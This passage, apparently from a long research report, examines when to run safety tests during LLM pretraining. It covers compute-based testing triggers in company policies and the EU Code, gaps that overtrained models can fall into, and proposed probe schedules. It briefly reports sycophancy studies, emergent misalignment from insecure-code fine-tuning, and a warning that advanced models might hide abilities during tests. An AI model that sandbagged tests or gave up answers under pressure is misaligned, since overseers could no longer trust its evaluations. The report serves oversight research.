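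The order of the training data can matter even when the mixture stays the same. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens each, one in random order and the other in the simple-to-complex ordering. The ordered run predicted mathematical text slightly better (0.94 bits per byte against 0.97) and code much better (0.81 against 1.99), but did slightly worse on three general benchmarks. The two code evaluations were not properly matched, so the team treats the gap on code as evidence only of the direction of the effect.

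The learning rate also complicates comparisons between checkpoints. The ZGCM team held it constant throughout general pretraining, which makes these checkpoints easier to compare than those from runs in which it falls. But when general pretraining of ZGCM-1 ended, the team halved the learning rate and changed the data again at the same time, so the effects of the two changes overlap.

### How a short warm-up changes the tokens needed

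A recipe can also change before pretraining begins. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested a warm-up on sequences without human language. Their main warm-up used strings of several kinds of brackets. Every bracket must eventually close, but pairs may cross, as in ( [ ) ]. The model trained on these strings for 500 updates, then began ordinary pretraining from the resulting weights.

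For a 3-billion-parameter model, the warm-up saved at least 21 billion tokens of pretraining. At the main run's batch size, 500 updates would process only about 1 billion tokens. A developer who measured when an ability appeared without the warm-up, and then added the warm-up, could therefore forecast the ability at least 21 billion tokens too late, which is worse than forecasting it too early if the ability is dangerous.

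The gain seems to come from the brackets rather than the extra training alone, because the same number of updates (500) on ordinary text changed the average benchmark score by no more than 0.4 points. With brackets, the average score rose by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and data mixture. It did not improve for two of the three model sizes trained on OLMo 3's mixture. Most combinations had only one run, so some of the differences between mixtures may be due to chance.

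Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the benchmark gains came only from warm-ups that made the model better at retrieving text from much earlier in a passage, such as repeating a list of nouns. This is close to what an induction head does, which may be why so short a warm-up has a lasting effect. Earlier researchers had thought instead that brackets taught the model something like grammar. The longest runs had only 100 billion tokens, so the study can't show whether the saving grows with the length of training. If it stayed at 21 billion tokens, it would hardly matter in a 15-trillion-token run.

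### Large gains from little further training

Training after general pretraining can matter far more per token. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models from 2024 in a newsletter post written with contributors from Google DeepMind. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1 at its high setting scored 77%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training behind o1 took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that spending the same amount on further pretraining would have achieved almost nothing.

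OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and the compute figure is a guess. o1 also reasons for longer before it answers, so the comparison mixes the effects of training and of extra computation at the time of use. A better documented case in the same post is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 reinforcement learning updates. Those updates took a substantial amount of compute, about a fifth as much as pretraining.

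ZGCM-1 offers a 2026 example. After general pretraining came mid-training, 600 billion tokens with much more reasoning, instruction and agent data and progressively longer texts. To follow the model's progress, the team gave successive checkpoints a short round of fine-tuning on the same examples and then tested them:

| Benchmark | End of general pretraining | End of mid-training |
|---|---|---|
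| MATH-500 | 35.8% | 74.1% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 43.3% | 73.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 29.6% | 72.6% |
| MMLU | 44.2% | 72.6% |

Mid-training added 14% to the token count but doubled the score on MATH-500. GSM8K had risen by two points in the 1.4 trillion tokens before mid-training, so anyone who extended the pretraining curve for mathematics would have forecast almost no further progress.

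The size of the jump is less certain than its existence, partly because the last checkpoint received three passes of fine-tuning and the earlier ones two. Some of the gain may also come from recovering knowledge that fine-tuning had hidden at earlier checkpoints. At the end of general pretraining, the model scored about 60% on MMLU without fine-tuning but only 44% with it, although the two tests may have used different questions and prompts. A model already trained on instructions during mid-training would probably lose less when fine-tuned.

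### Counting tokens in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes it unclear which tokens to count. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable, so the training text is the model's own output. The ZGCM team tried reinforcement learning, although the released model comes from the fine-tuning stage. In one set-up, each update used eight attempts at each of 384 problems, or 3,072 attempts of up to 65,536 tokens each, which could total 200 million tokens. On mathematics problems, however, the checker marked each attempt only right or wrong, so the new information from outside the model was at most 3,072 verdicts per update. Adding these tokens to the 4.19 trillion from pretraining would combine two quite different kinds of data.

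The 6ND rule also fails here because generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes another 6N, for a total of 8N. The ZGCM team discards all eight attempts at a problem if they earn the same reward, since they provide no useful comparison. Generating each of those tokens still takes about 2N operations, but they aren't included in the training count.

Token counts also leave out the computation used to generate synthetic text and to train the teacher models used in distillation. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 used about 25% of the model's pretraining compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. A student's token count doesn't measure its teacher's capability, which largely determines what the student can learn, as the distillation experiments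 on modular addition also suggested.

### Why a raw checkpoint can understate ability

A pretrained model continues text, so it may not show what it can do when given a test question. Snell and colleagues compared prompting with a few solved examples to fine-tuning on the task, using checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. With fine-tuning, accuracy began to rise at a higher training loss, and so in weaker models, than with prompting. With more fine-tuning examples, it began to rise in even weaker models.

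They used this shift to forecast when prompting alone would work. They described accuracy with a line that stays flat and then bends upwards,

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the score before the ability appears, A is the slope afterwards and E is the loss at which the rise begins. They let E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples n (this n has nothing to do with test size):

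E(n) = k × (log n)^α + C,

with k, α and C fitted to the data. Reducing n to the handful of examples in a prompt gives the forecast.

Snell and colleagues fitted these formulas to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which were still at or near chance with prompting, and checked the forecasts against the larger models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the actual loss. The forecasts worked at up to 4.3 times the compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only about twice the compute on CommonsenseQA and a grammar test. This is one of the few methods that works before an ability shows up in benchmark scores, when scaling laws for those scores have no trend to fit.

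Many of the errors were well below 0.1 nats, but a difference of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in training data. Under the re-estimated Chinchilla constants, a 7-billion-parameter model's loss falls by 0.1 nats when its training data grows from about 120 billion tokens to 1 trillion. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to a hard programming test that every Llama 2 model had failed, and forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters. Nobody can check this forecast, because Meta never trained a Llama 2 model that large.

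### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Snell and colleagues could not tell whether fine-tuning reveals an ability that the checkpoint already has or speeds up the learning of a new one. An evaluator needs to know which, because the ability existed at the checkpoint's token count only in the first case. *Bits That Count* (2026) proposes measuring, in bits, how much the model learns during fine-tuning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) sets out the theory.

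The measure works as follows. Before the model trains on each example, record how improbable it found the correct answer, in bits. Add these costs over all n examples, then subtract what the answers would cost under the final model:

excess description length = Σ (cost before training on each example) − n × (average cost under the final model).

In an invented example, a model already knows how to answer but not which format to use. Its loss is 5 bits on the first of 100 examples and 0.1 bits on each of the other 99, which is also its final loss. The excess is 5 + 9.9 − 10 = 4.9 bits. Another model has to learn the subject. Its loss is 1 bit on each of 5,000 examples before falling to 0.1, so its excess is 4,500 bits. If the answers are random, the excess is near zero because the model never gets better at predicting new ones.

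*Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance if the model already has the ability. Teaching a model an ability it lacks, to the same level, takes orders of magnitude more bits. The result held for several model families, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. This suggests fine-tuning each checkpoint on a very small, fixed set of examples and treating the ability as present if the model then performs well. Needing only a few bits is weaker evidence that the model already had an ability when that ability matters only on rare inputs, because learning about rare inputs adds little to the measured number of bits.

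Refusals can also lower a score, though mainly after pretraining. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology. Scores rose partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. An evaluator who tests only the finished version, which still refuses, would miss both gains.

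### Dangerous abilities on successive checkpoints

Nobody appears to have published results from testing successive pretraining checkpoints of an open model on hazardous biology or hacking. The closest studies compare finished models or stages of post-training, or track a related behaviour.

In biology, *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 3 family, gives post-trained models' scores on WMDP, a benchmark of proxy questions about weapons. The developers kept WMDP separate from the safety tests they used during training. O'Brien and colleagues also tested finished models. Their improved version of the biology questions leaves out those that three other models could answer from the options alone, so it would suit a study of checkpoints, though it would still measure knowledge and not the ability to carry out an attack. Researchers could run that study now on OLMo 3's hundreds of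 public checkpoints.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, in April 2026, with the biological content filters switched off. On its tests of expert knowledge, the model beat every human expert's score. Tests this late can show that a model has an ability but not when the ability first appeared.

The published comparisons for hacking cover post-training. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares three models before and after post-training on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string. Their success rates rose from 33% to 46%, from 46% to 52% and from 28% to 40%. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares a security model before and after reinforcement learning and finds gains of 5.8 and 9.7 points on two tests of threat analysis. These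 gains came without further general pretraining, so no one could have predicted them from the number of pretraining tokens.

Willingness to help with harmful requests can fall and then rise again during post-training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) covers twelve checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. On one benchmark, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. In the instruction-following branch, supervised fine-tuning cut this rate to 3.0%, training on preferences between answers raised it, and the final model's rate was 3.9%. These figures measure refusals, so they don't measure what the model was able to do.

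The closest work to a test of deception is on sycophancy, in which a model gives up an answer because the user disagrees. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open training histories, 504 of them from pretraining. They gave each checkpoint a short moral story and a verdict it had supposedly already reached. Then the user either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark. They measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after the opposing opinion than after the neutral remark.

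Token count would have been a poor guide to when this appeared:

- K2-Horizon, with 3.7 billion parameters, already gave way at its first public checkpoint, with no clear trend over the next 52.
- In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the effect jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 updates, when mid-training introduced data containing instructions.
- In the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, it stayed low through 15 trillion tokens, then rose from 10 to 27 points with supervised fine-tuning.

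These models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't prove that instruction data caused the change. But the timing in OLMo 3 fits that explanation well. Apertus is a partial exception, because its pretraining text also included some instruction-style material.

Huang and Cai then looked at which stories made a model give in to pressure. Pretraining checkpoints predicted little about where the released model would give in, apart from stories on which a model changed its answer even without pressure. Which stories made a model give in was determined mostly in post-training, and differed between models built from the same base. For Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, using its own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, compared with 19% when using another model from the same base. An evaluator can therefore use a base checkpoint to learn whether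 the tendency exists, but needs a checkpoint from the model's own post-training to predict where the model will give in.

Even a repeated test may detect a tendency at one checkpoint and not at the next. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned successive OLMo 3 checkpoints on insecure code and measured how often the resulting models preferred harmful answers when asked unrelated questions. This preference appeared and disappeared from one pretraining checkpoint to another.

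## When developers and regulators test models during training

A thorough safety test takes weeks, and a bad result may force the developer to pause training, so developers try to decide in advance when to test. Leading companies have published rules for this since 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all first set tests for each time effective compute grew by a certain multiple. All three later switched to looser rules, and none chose a token count.

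### Anthropic's rules from 2023 to 2026

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models and safeguards into levels based on danger. Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. If a model showed warning signs and the matching security measures weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

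Anthropic combined the fourfold interval with a sixfold safety buffer, aiming to design tests that would give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. In the worst case, a model is just below the warning level at one test and has four times as much effective compute at the next. Its effective compute can then grow by a further factor of 6/4 = 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous. If effective compute rose in proportion to tokens, evaluators who got this warning at 5 trillion tokens would have until 7.5 trillion to finish the tests.

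This works only if someone can build a test that gives a warning at the right point before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that in one domain it had not designed its tests around the buffer, because its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. Some tests also lacked basic ways of drawing out ability, such as asking the model to reason step by step, and one round of tests finished three days late. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, partly because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

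Version 2.0, in October 2024, dropped the sixfold buffer and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic had found that with the shorter interval, its teams prioritized frequent tests over better ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept this arrangement. A preliminary check determined whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a full assessment. A model met this standard if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. It then went through a full assessment, ideally finished within about a month. For a model just below a danger threshold, the company could choose to test after a less than fourfold increase in effective compute.

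Anthropic also changed its definition of effective compute. In 2023 it proposed to track effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set. By 2025, a K-fold rise meant an improvement on relevant tasks, such as coding and science, equal to what K times the training compute would have given the baseline model. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question. The newer definition is better for safety, but it makes the trigger much less of a forecast. To know whether effective compute has risen fourfold, the developer must already be testing the model on coding and science during pretraining, so in practice it uses quick tests to decide when to run more demanding ones.

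Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and does not set a multiple of training compute that triggers testing. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also analyses a new model when releasing it if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, and analyses a model in internal use within 30 days of finding that it poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These rules cover models already in use, so they don't specify when to test a checkpoint during pretraining.

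The consequences of a bad result have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the first policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The 2026 policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers don't. Better timing is less useful if the developer has not decided how it will respond to the result.

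Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before internal deployment, which would catch some models between reports. It also acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A report every few months is poorly suited to catching such a change during training.

### Other companies' multiples

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set the aim of testing at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's fourfold step fell between the two. The largest multiple was three times the smallest, which suggests that the companies chose them by rough judgement and not by measuring how fast abilities appear.

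In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both dropped the numerical thresholds that determined when they would test a model. OpenAI's April revision covers deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold, including some agents that only its own staff use. Google DeepMind said in its February revision that it would regularly test its most powerful models, and also test models that might show an exceptional jump in capability. These rules are more flexible, but outsiders can no longer calculate when a test is due.

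### Trigger points in the European Code

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so needs special scrutiny, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can use the 6ND rule to estimate before training starts whether a model will exceed this threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, a dense model exceeds it if it has more than about 83 billion parameters. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model would have reached it after about 4.1 trillion tokens.

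A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers of such models can comply with the Act. Drafts gave a two- to fourfold rise in effective compute as an example of when to test, but the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) has no number. Under it, developers run light tests, which can be automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life, and carry out a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market. If the light tests give cause for concern, the developer must look more closely or start the full assessment early.

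Each developer chooses its own trigger points and has to justify them. The Code's examples are time, training compute, stages of development, user access, the computation used when answering, and the tools and permissions a model has. Tokens are not on the list, but it is open-ended, so a developer could presumably argue for them. Including stages of development is better than using a multiple alone, because some of the largest gains come when the training data or method changes.

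The Code also requires a developer to estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, and to state its assumptions and uncertainties. Samwald and colleagues allow the estimate to be a range of dates or a probability distribution, which seems wise because the point at which a capability emerges varies so much between runs.

### The case for compute and the case against fourfold steps

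In their 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend using training compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, though they do not treat it as a measure of danger. They argue that a developer can estimate compute before training, that measuring it costs little, and that outsiders can check the figure against records of chip use. It is also hard to cut compute without losing capability.

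Compute is clearly better than tokens for setting a threshold across models, because a token threshold would treat models with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters alike if both trained on 20 trillion tokens. Within a single run the two measures are interchangeable, so this advantage doesn't apply to choosing which checkpoints to test.

The best-known difficulty with fourfold steps in compute comes from Anthropic's own models. In June 2024 it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, its previous best model. Anthropic said the new model had not reached the fourfold step that would trigger its full protocol. It ran safety tests anyway, but the compute rule alone would not have required them. The result shows that a skill close to those that worry hacking evaluators can improve a great deal within one step,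 though one coding test doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

Later training stages make such gaps more likely. Mid-training doubled ZGCM-1's score on competition mathematics but added only 14% to its token count, far less than a fourfold rise in raw compute. Anthropic's calendar limit was meant to catch gains from fine-tuning, but a developer can finish several stages of training in six months.

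Calendar limits also weaken when progress speeds up. In an example in version 3.4, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months, so a six-month limit would require a test sooner. If the rate of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. A fourfold increase would then take only 3.8 months, and a six-month limit would allow a ninefold increase between tests. A developer that followed both rules would test after six months or a fourfold increase, whichever came first.

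### How an overtrained model can slip between steps

An argument on the online forum LessWrong is that overtrained models can gain abilities before they reach the next level of effective compute at which they would be tested. Whether this can happen depends on how the developer measures effective compute.

Take an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its raw compute rises fourfold between 5 and 20 trillion tokens, from 2.4 × 10²³ to 9.6 × 10²³ operations. Now suppose the developer tracks effective compute through the loss, as Anthropic proposed in 2023. The calculation, with the re-estimated Chinchilla constants, has three steps:

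1. The model's loss falls from 2.038 nats at 5 trillion tokens to 2.019 at 20 trillion.
2. The most efficient model with a loss of 2.038 would need about 8.6 × 10²² operations. The most efficient one with a loss of 2.019 would need about 1.4 × 10²³.
3. Effective compute has therefore risen by a factor of only about 1.65.

The last fourfold increase in effective compute starts at about 1 trillion tokens and finishes at the end of the run, at 20 trillion. A developer who tested at the start of that increase would not have to test again until the end, so a single gap between tests would cover 95% of the run. With the unrounded 2022 constants, the gap starts at about 2.2 trillion tokens and still covers about 89% of the run.

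The loss changes little over that stretch, but the model could still learn a lot. A fact that appears 20 times in the first trillion tokens would appear about 400 times by the end, if the mixture stayed the same. In the experiments with invented facts, recall rose steeply over the first 300 exposures.

ZGCM-1 gives a rough idea of how much a model can improve in such a gap between tests. For a model of its size, the formula implies that going from 1 trillion to 4.19 trillion tokens raises effective compute by a factor of about 2.2, so a rule requiring a test after each fourfold increase, estimated from loss, would not have triggered one. Over roughly the same period, the model's score on reworded mathematics problems rose from 26% to 64%. The change of data mixture may explain part of the rise, but an evaluator would want to know about the higher score either way.

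A small model can also escape testing under a rule that compares it with an earlier, larger one. Suppose a company has fully tested a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion tokens, and then trains the 8-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion. The second run uses less than half the compute of the first and ends with a higher loss, so a rule based on either raw or effective compute would not require a test. Skipping the test is usually reasonable, since the larger model should be more capable in most respects. It is a mistake when the new corpus contains more hazardous material, or when the ability in question benefits more from extra text than from extra size.

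Anthropic's 2025 definition partly closes this gap because it uses performance on relevant tasks instead of average loss. But developers can only use it to detect abilities that resemble something in the automated tests.

### Schedules for a 20-trillion-token run

In the simplest case, a developer counts raw compute and places the last test at the end of training. If the developer tests at each fourfold increase in compute, the tests fall at 1.25, 5 and 20 trillion tokens. A dangerous skill that appears just after 6 trillion tokens would then go undetected until 20 trillion, or for about 70% of the run.

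If each test comes at k times the training data of the previous one, the final gap between tests covers a share 1 − 1/k of the run. That is 50% for doubling, 75% for fourfold steps and 83% for sixfold steps. Evenly spaced tests avoid this long final gap.

To compare compute use, suppose each full test includes fine-tuning that uses 1% of the training run's compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy used a similar figure. It counted a dangerous ability as present if post-training could bring it out for less than 1% of the cost of training.

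| Schedule | Full tests | Cost in compute | Wait for a skill that appears just after 6 trillion tokens | Longest possible wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold steps (0.56, 3.3, 20 trillion) | 3 | 3% | 14 trillion (70%) | 16.7 trillion (83%) |
| Fourfold steps (1.25, 5, 20 trillion) | 3 | 3% | 14 trillion (70%) | 15 trillion (75%) |
| Twofold steps (1.25, 2.5, 5, 10, 20 trillion) | 5 | 5% | 4 trillion (20%) | 10 trillion (50%) |
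| Every 4 trillion | 5 | 5% | 2 trillion (10%) | 4 trillion (20%) |
| Every 1 trillion | 20 | 20% | 1 trillion (5%) | 1 trillion (5%) |

Five evenly spaced tests cost the same as five at twofold steps, and they cut the longest wait between a skill appearing and the next test from 10 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. The average wait depends on when skills tend to appear. If they are equally likely to appear at any point in the run, the average is 3.4 trillion tokens with twofold steps and 2 trillion with even spacing. If they are equally likely to appear in each doubling from 1.25 trillion tokens onwards, the gap narrows, but even spacing still has the shorter average wait, at 1.9 trillion tokens compared with 2.6 trillion.

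Spacing tests by multiples of compute makes more sense for comparing generations of models, whose compute can differ by factors of hundreds. It also works when the developer doesn't yet know how long a run will be. But if the multiples are counted from the previous model, they can leave a whole run untested. If the last fully tested model used as much compute as the new run uses in its first 6 trillion tokens, a test at the next fourfold increase would come at 24 trillion, after training has ended.

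The table leaves out the time that testing takes. Suppose the run lasts 100 days, so the model processes 200 billion tokens a day. If a full assessment takes 30 days and training continues, the model processes another 6 trillion tokens before the result arrives. With a full assessment every trillion tokens, a new one would start every five days and six would be in progress at once. A small model can train even faster. On the 4,000 GPUs in the earlier example, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model would process 20 trillion tokens in about 20 days, so a 30-day assessment begun on the first day would finish after training ended.

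### Frequent probes with occasional full tests

A better schedule would probably combine cheap probes at short intervals with full tests at the moments when something is most likely to have changed. This is an inference from the experiments in the earlier sections, and nobody appears to have tried the whole combination. It has four parts:

- A short automated probe runs every 200 billion tokens, after a small, fixed dose of fine-tuning.
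- A full test starts when two consecutive probes show the ability, or when an internal precursor and early signs of the behaviour appear together.
- A full test also follows every change of data mixture or training stage, including the end of mid-training and each stage of post-training.
- If nothing has triggered a full test for 5 trillion tokens, the developer runs one anyway.

The probes would take very little compute. If each probe of the 8-billion-parameter model involves fine-tuning on 1 million tokens and generating 2 million tokens of answers, it takes about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations. A hundred probes would use less than 0.001% of the training compute. Writing good questions and having people check the answers would cost much more than the compute.

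False alarms are a bigger problem. If each probe has a 2% chance of a false alarm, a hundred independent probes have an 87% chance of producing at least one. Requiring two alarms in a row lowers the chance to about 4%. The true figure would be higher, because neighbouring checkpoints would be tested with the same badly chosen questions and their errors would not be independent. The requirement also delays detection by one probe, and it could miss an ability that comes and goes unless the developer tests neighbouring checkpoints after a single alarm.

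For the skill that appears just after 6 trillion tokens, the second positive probe would come by 6.4 trillion. If training continued during a 30-day assessment, the assessment would end at about 12.4 trillion tokens, 32 days after the skill appeared. With fourfold steps, the assessment would start 70 days after the skill appeared and end 100 days after.

A precursor might give an earlier alarm, but probably not early enough to avoid a pause. If the ratio that Howe found for copying applied here, the alarm would come at about 5 trillion tokens, some five days before the skill appears. A developer whose assessment takes 30 days would have to pause training for about 25 days to get the result before the skill appears, or have a much shorter version of the full test ready. Agreeing in advance to pause after an alarm could matter more than doubling the number of probes.

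Parts of the combined schedule have some precedent. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed developers to start with simple multiple-choice tests and run thorough ones only if the model did well. The European Code has the same two layers. The combined schedule mainly adds the short interval between tests, the internal signals and the automatic test after a change of data or training stage.

The main weakness of testing during training is that tests find only the abilities someone thought to look for. Tests on checkpoints from the middle of pretraining can also understate ability, so Anthropic expected to adjust their difficulty. It also warned that a more advanced model might know enough about its situation to hide its abilities during some tests, which changing the testing schedule would not prevent.

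### A waiting period after training

In late November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. The speed limit would apply once a model exists. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

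Sixty to 90 days is enough for two or three consecutive assessments of a month each. A new model would trigger the wait whatever multiple of compute it used, so the wait would also cover an overtrained model that used little compute. It would apply only if the model were significantly more capable, which someone would have to measure. The wait also restricts only one use of the model. A thief could steal a dangerous checkpoint halfway through pretraining, so tests during the run would still be necessary.

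Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. This is about half the month its 2025 policy allowed for a full assessment. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

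Forecasters have mostly judged the wait by how much it would slow AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with wide uncertainty. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks, and the six-week delay to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

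Both estimates come from the same group's model, so their broad agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. They also don't measure what an evaluator needs to know. A wait that hardly slows the field could still give evaluators time to find a dangerous ability before the AI model starts work on its successor, if they spend it testing.

Amodei also wants companies to complete a risk assessment whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. Lifland supports this. At the start of training there is no checkpoint to test, so the developer would have to forecast the model's abilities from its planned size, data and compute, and from tests of earlier models. The assessment could list the abilities that the planned data makes likely and the range of token counts at which each might appear. Evaluators could then use those ranges to decide when to run their first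 probes.
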